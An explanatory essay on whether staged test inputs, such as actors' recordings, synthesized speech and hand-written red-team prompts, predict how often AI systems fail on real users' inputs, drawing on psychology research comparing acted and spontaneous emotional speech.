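# Do acted and synthesized test inputs predict AI failures on natural inputs?

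## What would it mean for a staged test to predict real failures?

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff test it on inputs made or chosen for the purpose. For example, an actor or a speech program reads a line in an angry voice, or an engineer types a request meant to cause trouble. After release, the system gets inputs from people who want something from it and aren't testing it. The external validity of a test result is how far it holds outside the test conditions. The term comes from experimental psychology.

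Suppose a bank is about to launch a voice assistant on its phone line. The testers hire an actor, who demands in a furious voice that the assistant cancel a payment, and the assistant cancels it without checking who is calling. A month after launch, a customer calls who really is angry, because their rent has gone to the wrong account. This customer may speak in a tight, quiet voice where the actor was loud, and may break off mid-sentence. The assistant may or may not skip the identity check again. The actor's recording is decent evidence that it can, but almost no evidence of how often it will with real angry callers, which could be one in three or one in three thousand.

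Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. Most red-teaming inputs are staged, meaning that someone produced or picked them for a test. Natural inputs are the ones people produce for their own purposes. Staged speech can be acted, where a person portrays an emotion on request, or synthesized, where a text-to-speech (TTS) program generates the voice. For chat systems, testers write prompts by hand or have a language model write them, and sometimes they have a second model play the customer through a whole conversation (a simulated user). They also pick difficult prompts from records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual industry test as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and picked prompts. The picked prompts are staged only in how they were selected, since real users wrote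 them for their own purposes.

### Four kinds of prediction

People who say that a test "predicts" real failures can mean at least four things.

The least demanding claim is that the failure can happen at all. One recording on which the assistant skips the check shows this, at least for that recording. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers often want this sort of "existence proof" and aren't trying to measure anything. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on similar grounds in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), arguing that they can show what can occur even if it rarely does. But a clean test can't show that the failure can't happen. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when a failure is rare, a model capable of it will pass nearly as often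 as a model incapable of it, so a pass hardly helps tell them apart.

A staged test could also predict direction, meaning whether the failure becomes more or less common when a new model replaces the old one. It could predict ranking, meaning which of two models fails more, such as two assistants that the bank is choosing between. Finally, it could predict the rate, meaning how often the failure will occur in use. OpenAI makes forecasts by regenerating the last replies of real past conversations with a new model. It grades these forecasts on both direction and rate, and treats rate as the highest standard.

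A staged test can correctly predict which of two assistants fails less often and still be badly wrong about how often each one fails. Suppose the old assistant fails on 40 of 100 acted requests and the new one on 20, while in real use the old one fails on 4 calls in 1,000 and the new one on 2. The new assistant does better in both settings, but its 20% failure rate in the test is 100 times its rate in real use.

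Repeated tries can also show that a failure exists without showing how often it happens. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so if a prompt draws a harmful answer 1% of the time and a tester tries it 392 times, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues made this calculation for a published attack whose inventors had generated 392 answers to each prompt, under varied settings, and scored only the most harmful-looking one. The inventors reported success on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for a rival method that generated one answer per prompt. The harmful answers may all be genuine, but the 89% is the success rate for a user who asks 392 times, so it can't support the claim that the attack beats its rival.

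A test can also rank models wrongly when its measured failure rates are roughly right. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that each truly fail half the time, with an automatic judge that scores 80% of answers correctly for both. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures but also flags 30% of its harmless answers, it measures a failure rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless answers, it measures 46%. Both rates are fairly close to the true 50%, but a buyer would conclude that the second model is clearly better. Kaur adds that a test set large enough to bound one model's failure rate may be much too small to tell two models apart.

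### The failure rate in real use

To see where a staged test loses its grip on the real rate, sort the inputs into kinds. For the bank these might be furious, irritated and calm calls. Then:

real failure rate = sum over kinds of input of (share of that kind in real use × failure rate on natural inputs of that kind)

The test's number has the same form, but it combines the share of each kind of input in the test with the failure rate on *staged* inputs of that kind. It can be wrong in two ways. An error of selection occurs when the shares are wrong. An error of realism occurs when the failure rate within a kind is wrong, because an actor's fury doesn't affect the assistant in the same way as a customer's.

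The two errors add up exactly. For each kind, write w for its share of real use and f for the failure rate on natural inputs; write v for its share of the test and g for the failure rate on staged inputs. Summing over kinds,

test rate − real rate = Σ (v − w) × g + Σ w × (g − f)

The first sum is zero when the test has the right share of each kind of input, and the second is zero when staged inputs of each kind cause failures as often as natural inputs of that kind. Here is the bank example again, with invented numbers.

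| Kind of call | Share of real calls | Share of test | Failure rate, real callers | Failure rate, actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious | 2% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Irritated | 8% | 25% | 3% | 5% |
| Calm | 90% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The assistant fails on 0.89% of real calls and 16.4% of test calls, about eighteen times the real rate. Weighting the failure rates from the actors' calls by the shares of real calls lowers the estimate to 1.45%. This removes all of the selection error, and the remaining overestimate, by a factor of 1.6, comes entirely from the actors' lack of realism. No weights based on the real shares can remove it, because the error is in the last column of the table. Correcting it requires finding out how the assistant treats real furious callers.

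Realism errors can also make the estimate too low, which is more worrying for a safety test. If the developers trained the assistant on actors, it may handle acted anger very well. If the last column were 1% for furious calls and 0.5% for irritated ones, the reweighted estimate would be 0.51%, well below the true rate.

Reweighting requires knowing how common each kind of input is in real use and including every kind in the test. Before launch, those shares are often guesswork, and a kind of input that the testers never thought of has no measured failure rate to reweight. Kaur gives a small proof of the extreme case. If all the failures occur on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of real use, a system can pass the test without an error and still fail nearly all the time in use. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones,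 and evidence for that assumption.

There is some evidence that the link is weak for two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur compared their wording and meaning with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chat logs. On a similarity score based on wording, the prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against the real queries. A score based on meaning gave nearly the same gap. So the sets don't resemble ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble what real attackers type, but as Kaur says, there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

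Whether an error counts as selection or realism depends partly on how narrowly testers define the kinds of input. For example, the actors might all shout, while half of the bank's angry customers turn cold and curt. If "furious" is a single kind, the failure rate measured on the actors is wrong for that kind, and the error counts as realism. If testers split it into shouting and cold fury, part of the same error becomes selection, because the test has too much shouting and no cold fury. Reweighting can then correct that part, provided that testers record some cold fury. Relabeling can't fix a staged input with a feature that natural inputs never have, such as an artifact of the speech program.

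The two errors affect the four kinds of prediction differently. Bad selection does little harm to a claim that a failure exists, because rare calls still occur in real use and testers who oversample them will find their failures sooner. Poor realism can make the claim false, if the assistant fails only on a sort of anger that no caller ever shows. Selection alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose 2% of calls to a phone line are furious and 98% are calm. Assistant A fails on 10% of the furious calls and 0.2% of the calm ones, while assistant B fails on 4% and 0.6%. In real use A is the better choice, failing on 0.40% of calls against 0.67% for B. But in a test with half furious and half calm calls, even if every recording came from a real customer, A would fail on 5.1% and B on 2.3%, so the bank would buy B.

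### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Campbell and Stanley separated two questions about an experiment in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in that particular experiment. External validity concerns which other people, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalizes to. They regarded internal validity as the minimum requirement and warned that the two often conflict, because features that increase one may weaken the other. For example, when an actor in a quiet studio reads the same sentence in six emotions, the tester knows that only the emotion changed, but the recordings lack most of what distinguishes a real call. Campbell and Stanley also listed "reactive effects of experimental arrangements" among the threats to validity, meaning that people may respond differently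 because they are in an experiment. They wrote that even a microphone on the desk may change how a group interacts.

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the psychologist Egon Brunswik made a more specific complaint, that researchers took care over which people they sampled but almost none over which situations they put in front of them. One of his examples was a study of personality judgments that had 323 judges but films of just 15 students. Another was a newspaper report of a crowd that tried to tell a railroad president from a criminal, with only those two men to judge. Adding judges does not make up for having so few people to judge. His remedy, representative design, was to sample situations from a person's actual surroundings as one samples people from a population. In his own study of how well people judge size, an experimenter followed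 a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

Drawing on Brunswik's work, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, warn against oversampling situations that hardly ever occur and against using situations that don't exist. These warnings are close to selection and realism. Their best worked example concerns selection. Experimenters had long found that people are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions and rate how sure they are. In a 1991 experiment with the usual sort of selected questions, people were on average 66.7% confident and 52.9% correct, a gap of 13.8 points. When the experimenters instead asked about randomly drawn pairs of German cities, confidence was 70.8% and accuracy 71.7%, so the overconfidence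 disappeared. The suspected cause was that experimenters tended to choose questions on which a sensible clue misleads. For example, Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports, which suggests that it is bigger than Baltimore, but Baltimore had more inhabitants. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern after allowing for differences in difficulty between selected and randomly drawn questions.

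Dhami and colleagues also collected nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases, and the results were mixed. In one, livestock experts judged the breeding quality of pigs. They seemed to use nine to eleven traits when the pigs were described on paper, with the traits artificially combined, and fewer than three when the pigs were shown in photographs. In three others, the researchers concluded that the design made no difference. An unrepresentative test may therefore mislead, and finding out requires comparing it with a representative one.

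Brunswik also discussed an older data set in which people guessed emotions from photographs of an actor's poses. Their guesses correlated with the intended emotions at 0.92, which is extremely high for the field. He attributed part of this to a crude scoring scheme that put all the emotions on one line, and thought another part might come from conventional posing, where actor and viewer share a code for what anger looks like. If so, people's success with the poses would overstate their success with real faces.

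### Describing a voice

Checking the same suspicion for voices requires measuring them. Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter (2020), in *Good vibrations*, explain the common measurements in terms of how the body produces speech. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and the rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, or F0, measured in hertz (cycles per second). Listeners hear it as pitch. Researchers report its average and its variability, which is low in a monotone voice. The sound then passes through the throat, mouth and nose, which weaken some frequencies and strengthen others, called formants. Formants shift when the speaker moves the tongue or changes the shape of the mouth. Jitter is the small irregularity in F0 from one vibration to the next. All voices have some, but a lot of it makes a voice sound unstable. Speech rate is the number of syllables or words per unit of time.

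Emotion intensity is a different sort of measure because it is listeners' judgment of how strongly emotional a voice sounds. It is easy to confuse with voice intensity, the physical energy of the sound, which people hear as loudness. A customer who says very quietly that she will close her account can score high on emotion intensity and low on loudness.

Much of what researchers know about how these measures vary with emotion comes from acted speech. Of the 108 studies of positive emotion in the voice that Kamiloğlu and colleagues reviewed, 84 used acted speech and only 14 used spontaneous recordings. The standard description of a happy voice, loud with high and variable pitch, is therefore based largely on people acting happy.

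## How does re-enacted speech differ from the spontaneous original?

To measure how acting changes a voice, researchers need a real recording and an acted one that match in everything else, especially the words. In 1972, Williams and Stevens compared a radio announcer's report of the Hindenburg airship crash with an actor's re-enactment. Emotion affected the actor's pitch more than the announcer's, but this comparison involved only one announcer and one actor. Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences* (2011), having actors re-enact 80 clips from radio interviews.

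All of those actors had professional training, so any difference could have come from acting or from the way trained actors talk. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, 2015) therefore added 80 re-enactments by untrained speakers.

### How the researchers made matching clips

The radio clips came from interviews in which people talked about something that mattered a great deal to them, such as their child's death, a lottery win, a current threat or an injustice that infuriated them. The researchers left out talk shows and other staged settings. They labeled each clip by the situation, using sadness for talking about a loss, joy for winning or celebrating, fear for a threatening event and anger for verbally attacking someone. This gave 20 sad, 20 joyful, 18 fearful and 22 angry clips from 78 speakers. The labels have the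 advantage of not depending on how anyone sounded, but a speaker may not have felt the labeled emotion.

The researchers cut a fragment of at most five and a half seconds from each interview, choosing words that did not reveal the speaker's emotion. "Up to the crossbar" came from a frightened speaker and "I have known him for 43 years" from a grieving one. To check the wording, they showed only the transcripts to 64 people and asked which emotion each transcript expressed. If readers guessed a fragment's emotion better than chance, the researchers shortened or dropped it. Without this step, listeners could have recognized sadness from a sentence about a funeral, however the speaker said it.

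The 42 trained actors never heard the originals. Each got a sheet with the speaker's sex, a description of the situation that named the emotion ("she said full of joy"), and a transcript of a longer passage. The researchers asked them to imagine the situation, feel their way into it, speak the text in their own way and avoid their stage voice. They could repeat the passage as often as they liked and choose the best take. They didn't know which few words the researchers would cut out, so they couldn't emphasize the emotion on those words. The 39 untrained speakers, mostly students, teachers and office workers, followed the same procedure. The researchers recorded some re-enactments outdoors so that background noise wouldn't reveal which clips came from the radio.

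The match is imperfect because the radio speakers knew that a reporter was recording them, and some were recalling past events, so their speech was unscripted but not private. The researchers also couldn't compare loudness, because nobody had controlled the speakers' distance from the radio microphones, so the studies can't show whether actors shout more than angry people do. The group reused the same 80 radio clips in its later listening and brain-imaging work, so any oddity in the clips carries over to those studies.

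### What changed in the voice

The actors' versions had practically the same average pitch as the radio clips (188.7 and 188.8 Hz) and practically the same tempo (about 5.7 and 5.6 syllables per second). The researchers had expected the actors to exaggerate the usual signs of excitement by speaking faster, at a higher and more variable pitch, and with more energy in the high frequencies, but most of these predictions failed.

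Only the prediction about pitch variability held. In the 2015 comparison, pitch varied more in the acted speech. The standard deviation of F0 within a clip averaged 23.2 Hz for the radio speakers, 31.0 Hz for the trained actors and 33.1 Hz for the untrained speakers. For a voice centered on 189 Hz, 23.2 Hz is about two semitones and 31.0 Hz is a little over two and a half. The two acting groups did not differ reliably from each other, so stage training doesn't explain the difference between acted and radio speech.

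Training did seem to affect finer features of the vowels. In trained actors, the fundamental was stronger relative to the higher frequencies, and the first formant was spread over a wider band, which Jürgens and colleagues had earlier suggested might come from a breathier voice. Their measurements only partly support the conclusion in their 2015 discussion that untrained speakers resemble real ones more closely than trained actors do. The untrained speakers matched the radio speakers in the width of the first formant. But in the balance between the fundamental and the higher frequencies, they differed from the radio speakers nearly as much as the actors did, in the opposite direction. In peak frequency, the frequency at which a vowel is loudest, they were further off than the actors.

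### Did acting exaggerate the emotions?

Acting may change every clip in the same way, such as by making the melody livelier, or it may change some emotions more than others, such as by exaggerating anger. Suppose real angry speakers average 30 Hz higher in pitch than real sad speakers. If acted anger is also 30 Hz above acted sadness, acting has preserved the contrast between the emotions, even if every actor speaks 10 Hz too high. If the acted gap is 60 Hz, acting has exaggerated the contrast. Statisticians call the second case an interaction, because the effect of acting depends on the emotion. A tester can remove a constant shift with one correction, but exaggeration needs a separate correction for every emotion.

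In both studies, the researchers looked for an interaction between acting and emotion and found none. Acting shifted the voice but didn't detectably change how speakers expressed each emotion.

The 2011 study is weak evidence that acting leaves emotion's effect on vowels unchanged. It found no effect of emotion on the vowels, even in the real recordings, so it could hardly have shown that acting changed the effect. The vowels averaged only 0.08 seconds, which may be too short to carry much emotion. The 2015 result is stronger evidence because emotion did affect the vowels, with anger highest in both average pitch and peak frequency, and there was still no sign that the pattern differed between real and acted speech. But the effects of emotion were small compared with those in earlier research, so the study could have missed a moderate interaction between emotion and acting.

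More seriously, neither study tested whether the effect of acting on pitch variability depended on the emotion, even though acted and real speech differed most clearly on this measure. The researchers explained that melody depends heavily on the sentence, and the angry and sad clips contained different sentences. They could have avoided much of this problem by taking the difference between the acted and real versions of each sentence and comparing those differences across emotions, but they reported no such analysis. Actors may therefore have increased pitch variation in anger but not in sadness.

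The procedure also gave the actors little reason to exaggerate. They performed whole passages in context, and the researchers then cut out a few words that the actors hadn't known to emphasize. Jürgens and colleagues point out that the more usual procedure, asking an actor to put one emotion into one sentence, encourages stereotyped and overemphasized speech. A safety tester who asks an actor to say "cancel my payment" furiously is following the usual procedure. The Göttingen recordings are probably about as close to spontaneous speech as acted speech can get.

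### What listeners noticed

In the 2015 experiment each listener heard 60 clips, 20 from each group of speakers, and never heard the same sentence twice. For each clip they chose one of four emotions and judged whether it was authentic or play-acted. The article's figure of 228 listeners must be a misprint for 128, because its breakdowns by sex, occupation and age each add up to 128, as do the four sets of clips with 32 listeners per set.

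| Speakers | Pitch variability | Listeners answered "authentic" | Origin judged correctly | Emotion judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio speakers | 23.2 Hz | 72.7% | 72.7% | 46% |
| Trained actors | 31.0 Hz | 42.5% | 57.5% | 45% |
| Untrained speakers | 33.1 Hz | 50.9% | 49.1% | 43% |

Overall, listeners correctly judged whether a clip was play-acted 59.8% of the time. Because two thirds of the clips were acted, someone who answered "play-acted" every time would have scored 66.7%.

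The 72.7% for radio clips greatly overstates how well listeners could recognize authentic speech, because of response bias, a preference for one answer whatever the clip. Listeners answered "authentic" about 55% of the time, although only a third of the clips were authentic. Someone who always gave that answer would get every radio clip right without being able to tell authentic clips from the others.

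The unbiased hit rate corrects for this. It multiplies the share of radio clips that a listener called authentic by the share of that listener's "authentic" answers that were right. The chance level is the share of all clips that are authentic times the share of the listener's answers that are "authentic". For the person who always answers "authentic", both equal 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, so the score shows no skill. Jürgens and colleagues calculated the rate for each listener separately, but the published percentages allow a rough version for the whole group. About 44% of all "authentic" answers were right, which gives 0.727 × 0.44, or 0.32, against a chance level of 0.18. So listeners had some ability to recognize spontaneous speech, but not much.

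On the same measure, listeners recognized the trained actors as acting slightly but reliably better than chance. With the untrained speakers, they did so only for sadness. This would be surprising if listeners detected acting by its melody, because the untrained speakers had the most variable pitch of all. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that the trained actors' articulation made their acting easier to detect.

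Listeners abroad did about as well. In *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013) played the radio clips and the trained actors' versions to 120 people in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. The Romanians and Indonesians spoke no German. Half of the clips were acted, and listeners correctly told acted from authentic clips 58.7% of the time, again with a strong bias toward answering "authentic".

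### Acted anger and real sadness

On average, listeners recognized the emotions about equally well in all three groups of speakers, but that average combines two differences that partly cancel out. Anger was easier to recognize when it was acted, and sadness was easier to recognize when it was real. *Authenticity affects the recognition of emotions in speech* (Drolet, Schubotz and Fischer, 2011) reports large gaps in an experiment with 24 German women. They recognized anger in 60% of the acted angry clips and 39% of the real ones, and sadness in 45% of the acted sad clips and 60% of the real ones.

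The pattern recurred in all three countries in the 2013 study, and for the trained actors in 2015, when the researchers used unbiased hit rates. In 2015 listeners also recognized real joy better than the actors' joy. Listeners also recognized the untrained speakers' sadness less well than real sadness, but they did not reliably recognize those speakers' anger better than real anger.

Listeners probably take a lively melody as a sign of anger and a flat one as a sign of sadness. This would explain why acting helps them recognize anger but makes sadness harder to recognize, even if it changes every emotion in the same way. The same extra liveliness would make an angry clip sound angrier and a sad clip less sad. Some evidence for this comes from Drolet, Schubotz and Fischer (2014), who sorted listeners' earlier answers by the pitch variability of the clips in *Recognizing the authenticity of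 emotional expressions*. Clips that listeners had called sad were flatter than those they had called angry, fearful or joyful, and clips they had called play-acted were livelier than those they had called authentic. The groups overlapped a lot, so melody can only be part of the explanation. The actors may instead have exaggerated anger in particular, on the one measure that nobody tested by emotion.

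The first explanation matters for testing machines because a shift that is the same for every emotion can still cause different errors for different emotions, if the listener, human or machine, uses the shifted feature to tell them apart. If the bank's assistant relied on melody as people seem to, a test with actors would overstate how well it detects anger in customers and understate how well it detects sadness. These errors could cancel out in the average score, making it look accurate.

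### Differences that listeners can't name

The recognition results suggest that a tester can't confirm that actors' recordings are realistic enough just by checking whether a few colleagues can tell they are acted. People who could barely tell acted clips from real ones still heard different emotions in the two.

Brain imaging also suggests that listeners respond differently to real and acted speech. Drolet and colleagues scanned their 24 female listeners while they judged either the emotion or the authenticity of the clips. Real clips produced more activity than acted ones in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about what others have in mind, and in the retrosplenial cortex, which helps to retrieve memories. This happened even when the women were judging only the emotion. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought an actor's hidden intention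 would give listeners more to work out. They later suggested that listeners draw more on their own experience when they hear real emotion, which is plausible, but the scans can't confirm it.

The effect has not consistently appeared in the same brain regions. In a follow-up, *Explicit authenticity and stimulus features interact to modulate BOLD response* (2013), 18 women judged only emotions, and on most trials a label told them, rightly or wrongly, whether the clip was authentic. According to the 2014 paper, the extra prefrontal activity for real clips did not recur. Instead, acted clips produced more activity in hearing areas and in the temporoparietal junction, another region involved in thinking about other minds. Both scanning studies found that the brain responds differently to real and acted speech, but the location and direction of the difference depend on the task. *The neural basis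 of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* reports that electrical recordings of 32 listeners also showed differences between real and acted sounds, in two early responses that usually peak about a tenth and a fifth of a second after a sound begins.

### Were the speakers acting or reading?

The main objection to these findings is that the actors, trained and untrained, had a script in front of them and weren't asked to memorize it, while the radio speakers made up their sentences as they spoke. People reading aloud have a different intonation from people talking, so the livelier melody may come from reading rather than acting. Jürgens and colleagues raise this objection but don't resolve it. Comparing trained with untrained speakers doesn't help, because both groups used the same transcripts.

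People usually pause more when they plan their words while talking than when they read, yet the real and acted clips had the same tempo, whether or not the researchers counted pauses. This is weak evidence, because a clip lasting less than two seconds has little room for a pause.

A better check is to have the same people read aloud and talk freely, without acting. Van Der Donckt, Kappen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecologically valid speech collection in behavioral research*, had Dutch speakers read a standard text and describe pictures in their own words. Their analysis suggested that the picture descriptions had the acoustic properties of spontaneous speech, and they warn that acoustic findings from one style of speech may not hold for another. This makes the objection plausible but doesn't show how much of the actors' livelier melody came from reading. The Dutch speakers were also calm,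 and reading an emotional passage may be different.

Fixed wording may even make speech less expressive. *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* pools results from earlier experiments. Stress raised pitch by 0.79 standard deviations in eight studies of spontaneous speech. In eight studies where speakers said standardized material, the rise was 0.14 and could have been zero. Only one study used both kinds of speech, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. But if a script does weaken the effect of a speaker's state on the voice, reading would have made the re-enactments less expressive, and the acting would have had to make up for that.

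In the most direct test, described in *Some non-F0 cues to emotional speech*, Erickson, Shochi and colleagues recorded an American woman who had recently lost her mother as she talked with someone over an audio link, sometimes crying. Five months later she imitated her own utterances with the emotion, imitated only their phrasing and intonation, and read them from a transcript. The plain reading shows the effect of a script without acting, and the emotional imitation adds the acting.

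The group compared the versions in *Exploratory Study of Some Acoustic and Articulatory Characteristics of Sad Speech* (2006), which also covered a second speaker. Real sad speech differed from read speech but resembled the emotional imitation in its high pitch and voice quality, although the speakers positioned their lips, jaw and tongue differently when imitating. Erickson, Menezes and Fujino (2004), in *Some articulatory measurements of real sadness*, had already found differences in articulation between real and imitated emotion. So having a transcript in view did not make acted sadness sound like reading, which counts somewhat against the objection. But the American speaker also heard the original through headphones as she imitated it, which the Göttingen actors did not. The results also come from only two speakers, both sad, so they don't establish whether the same holds for anger.

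An actor who reads a tester's line is both acting and reading, and either could explain why the recording differs from a real caller's. For a safety test, the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If reading is the cause, testers can have actors learn the situation and improvise, but if acting is, they need recordings of real callers. Researchers could separate the two by having the same speakers perform each passage from a script, perform it again from memory, and read it without emotion. If the performances lost their livelier melody without the script, reading would be the cause.

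## Do the differences hold across many recordings and kinds of expression?

The Göttingen comparisons matched real and acted speech word for word, but they all depend on the same 80 German radio clips. In *The Mirror to Our Soul*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) instead pooled recordings from many research groups, hoping that differences in speakers, sentences and microphones would even out in a large sample. They identified 45 candidate collections of emotional speech and obtained suitable recordings from 23, for a total of 1,877 clips. Each clip was a single sentence from an adult speaking English, French, German, Dutch or Swedish. They relied on the original researchers' labels to separate spontaneous clips from acted ones.

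### Acted clips are usually more intense

Three speech researchers and three students rated every clip for emotion intensity, from 0 (no emotion) to 4 (strong emotion). Acted clips averaged 1.58 and spontaneous ones 1.28. The gap is 0.39 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen spontaneous clip would sound more intense than a randomly chosen acted one roughly four times in ten. Acted clips also sounded a little more negative and had slightly better sound quality, and their emotion was slightly harder to identify from the words.

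Juslin and colleagues attribute these differences to how researchers make recordings. Researchers usually ask actors to express strong, mostly negative emotions while saying neutral sentences in a quiet laboratory. They often record spontaneous speech in settings such as group discussions, where people hold back. Weak emotion was common in the whole collection, and 781 of the clips scored 1 or less.

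The intensity gap arises from how recordings are selected. A typical set of acted recordings contains too much strong emotion, and a safety tester can correct this by choosing milder ones.

To see whether any difference remained after such a correction, the researchers dropped the noisy and unemotional clips and sorted the rest into low, medium and high intensity. They then drew 20 acted and 20 spontaneous clips at each level, though the high-intensity acted clips contained only 17 different sentences. Thirty-two students rated how genuine the emotion in each clip sounded, from 0 to 4. The spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and the acted ones 2.66, although the researchers had predicted no difference. The spontaneous clips also scored higher at every level of intensity.

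Listeners rated the high-intensity clips as slightly more genuine than the others. This counts against the common idea that acted speech sounds false because actors overdo the emotion.

The statistical test treated the listeners, but not the clips, as a sample from a larger population. Its result is therefore good evidence that other people would hear the difference in these 117 clips, but weaker evidence that they would hear it in other recordings. Brunswik long ago criticized this practice of sampling judges more carefully than the things they judge.

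### Why these listeners heard the difference

Listeners to the Göttingen clips could barely tell acting from real speech, probably partly because they had to choose between "authentic" and "play-acted". A listener who would rate a real clip 4 and an acted clip 3 on a scale would call both "authentic" in a two-way choice, and the difference would disappear. The acted clips these students rated averaged 2.66, above the scale's midpoint of 2, which stood for a mixture of genuine and posed emotion. Many of them might have passed as authentic in a two-way choice, as the Göttingen actors' clips often did. Ratings can't be converted into a success rate, so nobody knows how many of the 117 clips the students would have sorted correctly.

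The words could also have helped. The wording of the Göttingen fragments gave nothing away, whereas the students heard whole sentences. In the spontaneous clips of medium and high intensity, those sentences contained more verbal cues to the emotion. The six original raters had scored verbal cues and sound quality from 0 to 4:

| Emotion intensity | Verbal cues, acted | Verbal cues, spontaneous | Sound quality, acted | Sound quality, spontaneous |
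|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.73 | 0.65 | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| Medium | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.87 | 2.76 |
| High | 0.48 | 1.52 | 3.31 | 2.50 |

Juslin and colleagues reply that even the spontaneous clips had few verbal cues, and that clips with more of them didn't sound reliably more genuine (the correlation was 0.09). They had also told the students to judge the tone of voice and ignore the words. Their data support a stronger reply. If verbal cues made the spontaneous clips sound genuine, the gap in genuineness should have been largest at high intensity, where the gap in verbal cues was largest, but it was smallest there. At low intensity, the acted clips had slightly more verbal cues, and listeners still found the spontaneous clips more genuine.

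Wording could still matter in a way these ratings miss, because the raters judged whether the words revealed the emotion. A sentence can reveal nothing about the emotion and still sound like a researcher wrote it. The team used each sentence only once so that repetition wouldn't expose the acted clips, but a bland standard sentence may sound suspicious even the first time.

The actors also worked differently. In many of the pooled collections, they said standard sentences in a series of emotions, a more common procedure that the Göttingen researchers had avoided. The larger gap may therefore be the better guide to ordinary test recordings.

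### Does acting change each emotion differently?

Juslin and colleagues tested whether acting raises pitch variability more for some emotions than for others, which the Göttingen researchers did not test. They used 428 clips of anger, fear, happiness and sadness, and also examined 12 other acoustic measures. They analyzed low-intensity and medium-intensity clips separately, leaving fear out of the medium-intensity comparison. There were too few high-intensity clips to analyze.

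The pattern across emotions differed between acted and spontaneous speech on 5 of the 13 measures at low intensity and on 3 at medium intensity. With 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce one or two such results, so eight suggests that some of the differences are real. But they weren't consistent between the two intensities. Only the range of loudness within a clip differed at both, and there mild fear had a wider range when it was acted, while medium sadness had a wider range when it was spontaneous.

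Pitch variability was one of the five measures at low intensity. Acted happy clips varied more in pitch than acted sad ones by 1.13 standard deviations, while the difference for spontaneous clips was 0.03. The textbook contrast between a lively happy voice and a flat sad one therefore appeared almost entirely in the acted clips. An emotion detector that relied on this contrast would do well with actors but badly with mildly happy or sad customers. Angry clips had nearly the same pitch variability whether they were acted or spontaneous. At medium intensity, the pattern for pitch variability no longer differed reliably between acted and spontaneous clips.

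Two of the Göttingen findings did not recur in the pooled clips. Acted speech had a higher average pitch than spontaneous speech at both levels of intensity, and its pitch was not more variable overall. This may be because Juslin and colleagues matched the clips for intensity, or because they measured variability differently, as the range of pitch values without the highest and lowest fifths. Either way, a tester can't apply a correction derived from one set of actors to another.

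In *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion*, Dhamyal, Memon and colleagues (2019) looked for differences in individual speech sounds, or phonemes, such as "t" and "m". They trained a neural network to classify clips as angry, happy, sad or neutral, once on IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between actors, and once on CMU-SER, which consists of clips from podcasts and television. The network used the words of each clip to decide how much weight to give each part of the sound, a mechanism called attention. The researchers then counted which phonemes had received the most weight.

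The network gave more weight to consonants such as "t", "m" and "n" in natural speech, and to vowels in acted speech. The differences were statistically significant for all four emotions, and Dhamyal and colleagues concluded that acted recordings have moderate to low validity as stand-ins for natural ones.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The two collections had different speakers, topics and recording conditions, and the network may have responded to any of these. The researchers checked that phonemes occurred in similar proportions in both collections, but this doesn't rule out the effects of those other differences. The network also classified 72% of the acted clips correctly but only 52.4% of the natural ones. About half of the natural training clips were happy, so a program that always answered "happy" would have scored about 50% on them. If the network learned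 little about natural emotion, the phonemes it relied on are weak evidence of how people express it.

### Do listeners agree about real emotion?

Some psychologists suspect that only actors produce clear anger or sadness, and that real voices merely reveal how agitated the speaker is. If so, a test with distinct acted emotions would measure something that hardly exists in real calls. To check this, Juslin and colleagues played the 60 spontaneous clips to 17 people, who chose among eight emotions and "other emotion". On average, 46% of listeners chose the most popular answer for low-intensity clips, 58% for medium and 72% for high.

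The researchers compare the 72% agreement on intense clips with a chance level of 11%, because there were nine answers. That level is too low, because the most popular answer gets more than an equal share of votes even by chance. If 17 people pick at random, it gets about four votes, or 24%. The agreement on intense clips was still about three times that, and a standard measure that corrects for chance also rose with intensity, from 0.17 to 0.33 to 0.43. Real speech can therefore convey a distinct emotion when the emotion is strong. Many spontaneous collections are vague at least partly because they contain little strong emotion.

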